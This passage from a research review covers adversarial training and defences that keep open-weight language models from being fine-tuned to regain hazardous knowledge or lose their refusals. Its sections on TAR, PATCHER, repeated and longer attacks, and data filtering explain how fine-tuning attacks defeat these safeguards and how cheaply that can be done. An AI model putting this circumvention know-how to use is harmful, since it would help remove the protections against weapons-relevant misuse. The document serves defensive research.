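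Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the attacker's use of cross-entropy. Their experiment supports this explanation, but their attack, BETA, also searches more than PGD does. With ten classes, BETA runs nine searches per image, one for each incorrect class, so ten steps take about 90 gradient computations instead of PGD's ten. On ImageNet, it would need 999 searches per image. Giving PGD as many searches as BETA would show whether the objective or the extra search made the difference.

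Separating the objectives also removes the guarantee that Danskin's theorem provides. At the attacker's optimum, the slope of the score difference is zero for any pixel strictly inside its bound, but the slope of the cross-entropy may not be. When it is not, the defender's gradient should include an implicit term, which BETA-AT omits. With two classes the problem does not arise, because the same attack maximises both the cross-entropy and the score difference.

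### Cost and limits

Computation remains an obstacle on large data sets. Zhang and colleagues cite an ImageNet experiment from 2019 that used 128 GPUs. *Generalist++* (2025) still describes adversarial training at this scale as limited by computation, and reduces its own search from ten PGD steps to three. Its method, which combines ordinary and adversarial training, raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on unchanged ImageNet images from 64.02% to 65.48%. Accuracy under AutoAttack also rose, by 0.92 points, so accuracy and robustness do not always conflict. The improvement is small, however, compared with the average gap of 8.5 points that Bunzel found.

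The protection also depends on the bound chosen for training. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network resisted changes up to its training bound of 0.3, but its accuracy fell sharply for slightly larger changes. A network that is robust to small changes also does not necessarily categorise images as people do, as *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) argues using ImageNet models trained on three-step PGD attacks and 17 other robust models from RobustBench.

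## Training open-weight language models to resist harmful fine-tuning

Adversarial training simulates attacks that change only a model's input. When a developer publishes a language model's weights, an attacker can change the weights too. A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse and ban accounts. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026), such oversight is harder with open-weight models, because people can run them on their own hardware and remove their safety constraints.

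Fine-tuning on harmful data is one way to remove a model's refusals, and another is to edit its weights directly. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered this second way, compared with about 600 in 2024. Most research on defences concentrates on fine-tuning.

### The defender chooses the starting point

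The defender moves first and publishes weights w. The attacker then trains from w to lower a loss G on the harmful task and ends with new weights A(w). The defender's problem is to

minimise λ·S(A(w)) + R(w) over w.

S measures how good the fine-tuned model is at the harmful task, R measures how bad the published model is at ordinary tasks, and λ sets the balance between them. Without R, the defender could publish a model with random weights, which would be safe but useless.

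The defender controls only the weights w from which fine-tuning starts, because the attacker chooses the loss G. In data poisoning, by contrast, the outer party changes the loss that the inner party minimises. If every fine-tuning run reached the same global minimum, the result A(w) would be the same for every w and no defence could work. The defender therefore relies on the attacker having a limited budget or getting stuck in a poor solution.

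Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, assume that the attacker's computation is limited. They exclude attackers who could use a significant fraction of the computation used in the original training, since those attackers could train their own model without safeguards.

### How TAR simulates the attacker

Tamirisa and colleagues call their method Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). In its main application, it tries to keep a model from regaining knowledge relevant to biological, chemical or cyber weapons. They first apply an ordinary safeguard, which trains the model to turn its internal representations of restricted text into random noise. They then repeat four steps 750 times:

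1. Choose a simulated attacker and fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps.
2. At regular points along that run, measure S on restricted text that the simulated attacker did not use, and compute its gradient at the copy's current weights.
3. Compute the gradient of R at the original weights. R includes a penalty for changing the model's internal representations of harmless text.
4. Update the original weights using both gradients, then discard the copy.

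An earlier method set S to −G, which rewards the defender for raising the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the loss very high for the first few steps of fine-tuning, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They therefore chose an S that rewards high entropy, which means spreading probability widely over possible next tokens. With this choice, the simulated attacker eventually made little progress at any point in its run. Since S is not −G, the problem is a general bilevel one rather than a min-max one, so Danskin's theorem does not justify ignoring how the attacker's response changes with w.

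### The missing second derivatives

Step 4 applies a gradient computed at the fine-tuned weights directly to the original weights, w. This first-order approximation treats fine-tuning as adding a fixed displacement to w, so any change in w changes A(w) by the same amount.

For plain gradient descent with step size η, full unrolling would multiply the gradient by a factor I − ηH_t for each fine-tuning step, where H_t is the Hessian of G. TAR replaces all 64 factors with the identity matrix. This is cruder than truncated unrolling but saves a lot of memory, since storing 64 copies of a model with eight billion weights would take about a terabyte at two bytes per weight.

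The first-order approximation loses information about which changes will survive fine-tuning. Suppose a model has two weights, and G has a curvature of 1 in the first and 0 in the second. With η = 0.1, 64 steps of fine-tuning shrink any change to the first weight to 0.9⁶⁴ (about 0.1%) of its original size, but leave a change to the second intact. If the gradient of S after fine-tuning is (10, 1), the true hypergradient is about (0.012, 1). The first-order method uses (10, 1) instead, so it mostly changes the first weight, where fine-tuning will undo almost all of the change.

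In this example the first-order update still lowers S, though inefficiently. It also lowers S whenever the curvature stays constant during fine-tuning and the steps are small enough not to overshoot. In a deep network the curvature changes during fine-tuning, and a first-order update can then make the fine-tuned model more harmful.

### Results against 26 attackers

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. During training, they simulated six attackers for each type of knowledge, varying the data and learning rate. They then tested the model against 26 attackers for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other two types. They ran each test attack for 500 steps, nearly eight times as long as the simulated attacks, and repeated it with three random seeds.

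The test of restricted knowledge uses four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing gives 25%. The questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons, not instructions for making them. General knowledge is measured by the score on a broad test that leaves out subjects related to the restricted knowledge.

| Subject | Restricted knowledge, no defence | TAR, before attack | TAR, average after attacks | Best other defence, average after attacks | General knowledge, no defence | General knowledge, TAR |
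|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

TAR did much better than the other defences, but it lowered general-knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Giving S less weight made this drop smaller. With λ = 1 instead of 4, the biosecurity model scored 62.5% on general knowledge, but attackers raised its restricted-knowledge score to 39.9% instead of 35.2%.

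With only the initial safeguard, the biosecurity score rose from 27.3% before the attacks to 61.6% after them, so the simulated attacks during training provided nearly all the resistance. The biosecurity model could still benefit from harmless fine-tuning. Training it on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its biosecurity score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

TAR was less successful at preserving refusals of harmful requests. After fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time with the TAR model and 72.5% with the ordinary model. Before fine-tuning, they succeeded more often with the TAR model, at 31.4% compared with 14.7%.

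Average results also make a defence of this kind look stronger than it is, because a real attacker can try several settings and keep the best result. Tamirisa and colleagues report that resistance varied under some settings outside the range simulated in training. One type of attack had broken earlier versions of the defence. After such attacks, the model scored 58.7% on the biosecurity questions if training had not simulated this type, and 29.7% if it had. A defender can therefore repair a known weakness, but resistance to the other simulated attacks had not carried over to this one.

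### Repeating the attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested the published biosecurity model. They ran three 1,000-step attacks from the original evaluation five times each, with different random seeds. The best run of each attack scored above 60%, close to the undefended model's 70.5%. Small changes to the training settings, outside those TAR had simulated, made the attacks succeed more consistently.

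Tamirisa and colleagues later found a software error that helps explain the difference. Their first test attacks had presented the data only in orders that the simulated attackers had already used during training. After they fixed the error, the defence consistently resisted attacks for 500 steps, but results varied at 1,000. The defence had partly overfitted to its simulated attackers, much as a network trained on one-step attacks can fail against PGD.

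Qi and colleagues also question whether TAR removes knowledge at all. Without any fine-tuning, the first published version scored near chance on the standard test but above 45% when they put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this weakness to restricted material accidentally included in the data for preserving general ability. A cleaned version fixed the problem but overreacted to harmless biology questions. Its score on restricted questions also largely recovered after fine-tuning on data chosen to exclude the restricted knowledge. That data could not have taught the model the answers, so much of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

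### Simulating longer attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues found that longer simulated attacks gave longer resistance, but running a new attack for every update takes a lot of computation. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which reuses each attack for many updates. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the original model for 1,000 steps to give safe responses both with its own weights and with δ added to them, keeping δ fixed. Fifteen rounds take 4,500 attack steps, whereas running a new attack for each of the 15,000 updates would have taken 4.5 million.

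PATCHER also ignores second derivatives, and the paper estimates the resulting error. Suppose the real attack lasts T steps and the simulated one K steps, with K no larger than T. For a small learning rate η, the error relative to the true hypergradient is at most about

η[M₁T + M₂C(T − K)].

M₁ and M₂ bound the curvature of the attacker's and the defender's losses, and C bounds the size of the attacker's gradient relative to the defender's. The first term comes from dropping the second derivatives, so it remains even if the defender simulates the whole attack. The second comes from simulating too few steps and disappears when K = T. The result also assumes plain gradient descent and a defender who has the attacker's data.

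In the main experiment, each attack fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, for 2,000 steps on a mix of harmful examples and mathematics problems. The table shows how often the attacked model gave fully harmful answers to one set of test requests. PATCHER's simulated attacks used harmful examples from collection A. Booster is a defence that simulates a single harmful training step.

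| Defence | Attack with collection A | Attack with collection B | Attack with collection C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 68.2% | 77.7% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

PATCHER worked well when the attacker's examples resembled the simulated ones, but on collection C it was only slightly better than ordinary safety training. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training throughout. Its settings may not have suited this smaller model, and preserving refusals was already its weaker application.

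PATCHER gave little protection with 50 simulated steps. Protection improved rapidly up to 300 steps and more slowly after that. Reusing each δ for 200 updates instead of 1,000 lowered the 18.2% in the table to 8.8%, but required more simulated attacks. Training with PATCHER took 2.25 hours, compared with 1 hour for ordinary safety training and 2.5 hours for TAR.

### Attackers who keep training

An attacker can always train for longer than the defender simulated. Suppose the route to a harmful model crosses a nearly flat region, where each step covers 0.1% of the remaining distance. After 64 steps the attacker has covered only 6% of the distance, and the defence looks strong. But the attacker will have covered 39% after 500 steps and 97% after 3,375.

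Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested this by fine-tuning defended models for 3,375 steps on 9,000 harmful examples. They applied six defences to four models with seven or eight billion parameters and used three learning rates, for 72 runs in total. An automatic judge scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1.

Every defended model was more harmful after fine-tuning than at release, by 0.372 on average. The smallest increase was only 0.022, so a comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference, with the six defended models ending between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model at 0.528.

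The one clear exception was a defence called VAA, which kept harmfulness below 0.07 on the model Zephyr at every learning rate. However, VAA had reduced Zephyr's accuracy on general questions from 66.4% to 42.5% before the attack.

Other defences are designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general ability, so that the attacker gains nothing useful. CTRAP, for example, simulates a harmful training step and trains the resulting model to fail on ordinary conversation. On Zephyr at the highest learning rate, harmfulness still rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while general accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 50.1%.

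These results do not show how well longer simulations work, because only two of the six defences, Booster and CTRAP, simulate fine-tuning, and each simulates a single step. Zloczower and colleagues did not test TAR or PATCHER. They also ran each attack with only one random seed. They recommend measuring harmfulness and general ability throughout an attack instead of only at the end. *TamperTest*, a software framework for such evaluations, does this and combines the measurements into a single score.

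A developer can also fine-tune a model as an attacker would before deciding whether to publish its weights. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* described fine-tuning gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model was less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level. This approach doesn't require a hypergradient, because the developer only has to solve the attacker's problem for one set of weights. As in robust training, a weak search for the attack will underestimate the risk.

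### Filtering the pretraining data

All the defences so far start with a model that may already have learned the restricted material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed that material from the data before training. Their filter first flags documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The stronger version discards all the flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a more selective version, a small language model reviews the flagged documents and restores the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

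O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The filtered models performed about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times the resistance of the best defences applied after training. They left TAR out of the comparison because it takes a lot of computation, is difficult to run, and had damaged general ability in earlier tests.

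Filtering the training data needs no bilevel search, so it cannot overfit to a simulated attacker. It also makes attacks take longer, because fine-tuning has to teach the model the restricted knowledge instead of uncovering it. Consistent with this, fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore that knowledge in the filtered models, though it quickly undid a defence applied after training. However, O'Brien and colleagues ran only four fine-tuning attacks on each model, all at the same learning rate, and a better search might have restored the knowledge.

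Filtering also limits only what the model knows, so the filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when O'Brien and colleagues included one in the prompt. Adding a defence that disrupts the model's processing of harmful text prevented this, but no combination of defences they tested withstood fine-tuning together with such passages. Filtering probably works less well for harmful behaviours than for specialised facts, because a few examples can be enough to teach a behaviour, as Souly and colleagues showed with their 250-document attack.

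A developer who has already trained a model would have to start again to use filtering, whereas TAR and PATCHER can modify the existing weights. Even 10,000 steps is also not many for a determined attacker. The article *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the longest attack on the filtered models cost about $200. Each fine-tuning step costs more on a larger model, but its author knew of no rigorous study of how model size affects the number of steps needed to defeat a safeguard.
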